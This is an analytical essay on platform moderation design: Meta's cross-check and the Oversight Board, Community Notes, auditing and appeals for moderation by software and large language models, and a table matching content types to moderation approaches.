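The Board published its full opinion in December 2022. Its main finding, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, was that Meta had designed the programme more around its business than around users' rights. Meta told the Board that decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average.

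That delay explains much of the scandal. Suppose nine in ten of the posts the system flags from listed accounts do break a rule. For every innocent post it saves, cross-check then leaves nine violating ones up for five days, by which time most of their eventual viewers have seen them. This is justified only if wrongly removing a famous person's post is more than nine times as bad as leaving a violation up. Facebook may well have thought so, since wrongful removals made headlines. But fame makes both errors more harmful. If a footballer posts someone's private images, the victim suffers far more than if an unknown user had posted them, because millions of people see the post. Facebook's programme reduced wrongful removals by leaving more violations up, and Facebook kept quiet about it, so when people found out, they saw the programme as a privilege for the famous.

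A better version would review posts within minutes or hours, hide the most dangerous ones until then, and publish the grounds for listing an account. The Board recommended the last two in some form. In 2023 Meta agreed to carry out most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but it declined to mark listed accounts publicly.

Choosing which accounts to protect is still a problem. After Instagram suspended the No Kings coalition in October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) asked why Meta had not put the group's accounts on the cross-check list. It also said that an internal team of experts should have dealt with the restrictions on President Lula's advertising accounts. Meta had earlier been criticised for protecting too many celebrities. Both criticisms can be right, because a list based on who could embarrass the company or bring it business favours celebrities and will easily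 leave out a coalition that matters for one weekend.

### What outside judges can do

The Board can overturn Meta's decision on a single post, and Meta has promised to obey, but the Board's wider recommendations are only advice. Facebook's biggest attempt to hand the Board a political decision went badly. In 2021 Facebook asked it to rule on the indefinite suspension of Donald Trump. The Board upheld the suspension but said that Facebook could not make up an open-ended penalty, and gave the company six months to choose a proper one, so Facebook still had to make the decision itself.

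Outside review is also slow. In November 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes abroad. The Board's answer, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, came four months later. A wait that long would not help someone whose account is suspended on the day of a protest. The opinion advises keeping notes out of countries in conflict and those with a history of organised disinformation, and being careful around elections. In June 2026 Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* that it was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation on how to weigh these risks.

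The Board has been more useful at getting information out of Meta. Its cross-check opinion published figures on delays that Meta had never released. Just Security argues that this kind of private court can be a meaningful check on a platform's power. But the Board depends on what Meta is willing to show it and let it publish. Because Meta gave it figures on Community Notes in confidence, the Board said its opinion could not measure how well the programme works. Its access to Meta's LLM moderation system is also confidential. Since its review of Brazil's 2022 vote, the Board has been asking for public measures of how well Meta protects elections, but Meta has not provided them.

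### Published rules, audits and appeals

X's notes programme shows how openness lets outsiders test a different design. Because X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, Laprevotte could replay 857,256 notes through another publishing rule. This rule displays a note if it has stronger support and weaker opposition than several notes X has already published. It would have displayed 35,945 additional notes, which raters judged about as good as the ones only X's rule displayed. Nobody outside Meta can run such a test on Meta's notes.

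A firm that uses an LLM to moderate could publish the exact rule the model receives, the model's name and version, and example posts with the expected verdicts. The version matters because GPT-3.5's behaviour changed a lot between two releases in 2023. Spammers would read the rules too, so this suits disputed speech better than scams. In *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), 33 people who work in or around moderation agreed that good moderation is transparent and accountable, and blamed commercial incentives for the lack of both. Their opinions are informed, but they don't show whether openness reduces complaints.

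Measuring how often moderation software breaks a firm's published rules takes an audit. Rechecking about 1,000 removals is enough to measure one tool's precision, so measuring it separately for five rules in 20 languages takes about 100,000. If three people judge each post and each person handles 200 a day, the work takes seven people about a year. Meta could easily afford this, and the results would have helped it in Brazil, where it could not show a court that its mistakes fell on both sides. Audits of missed violations cost far more. There is no settled method yet for auditing LLMs, and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public how to test and audit them.

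Appeals correct individual errors, which an audit only finds. Tool B on the invented platform wrongly removes 99,900 posts a day. If 70% of the people who wrote them appeal and reviewers always decide correctly, about 30,000 wrongful removals a day remain. The tool's precision rises from 88% to 96%, and its break-even ratio rises from 7 to about 23, so a firm that thinks a wrongful removal is 10 times as bad as a miss can now use it. If a tenth of the 700,000 correct removals are also appealed, there are about 140,000 appeals a day, which would take 140 reviewers handling a thousand each.

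Those numbers depend on people appealing. Under 3% of YouTube's removals led to an appeal in 2020, and at rates that low, appeals barely change the total. Appeals therefore have to be easy to find and fast for people who could lose something that day, and the reviewer has to be able to overrule the software.

### Matching the design to the content

The choice of design depends mainly on whether people agree about the rule, whether the speech harms anyone other than the reader, and how quickly the harm happens. The table is for a platform that can afford some human reviewers.

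| Content | Political risk | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images, spam, scams | Low | Automatic removal, with a quick human appeal |
| Threats, published home addresses, incitement | Medium | Automatic hiding when the software is very sure, and a person's review within hours |
| Swearing, nudity, gore | Low to medium | Filters that users set, with a warning before posting |
| Insults to groups, where people dispute the definition | High | A published rule, a high threshold for removal, and audits by language and target group |
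| False claims that are not urgent | High | Crowd-sourced notes, or a label that cites its source |
| False claims that could hurt someone today, such as a fake cure or the wrong polling date | High | An immediate label and openly reduced reach, then human review, because notes arrive too late |
| Any action against a candidate, newsroom or protest group | Very high | A person's check before the action, by staff on duty, with published grounds for who qualifies |
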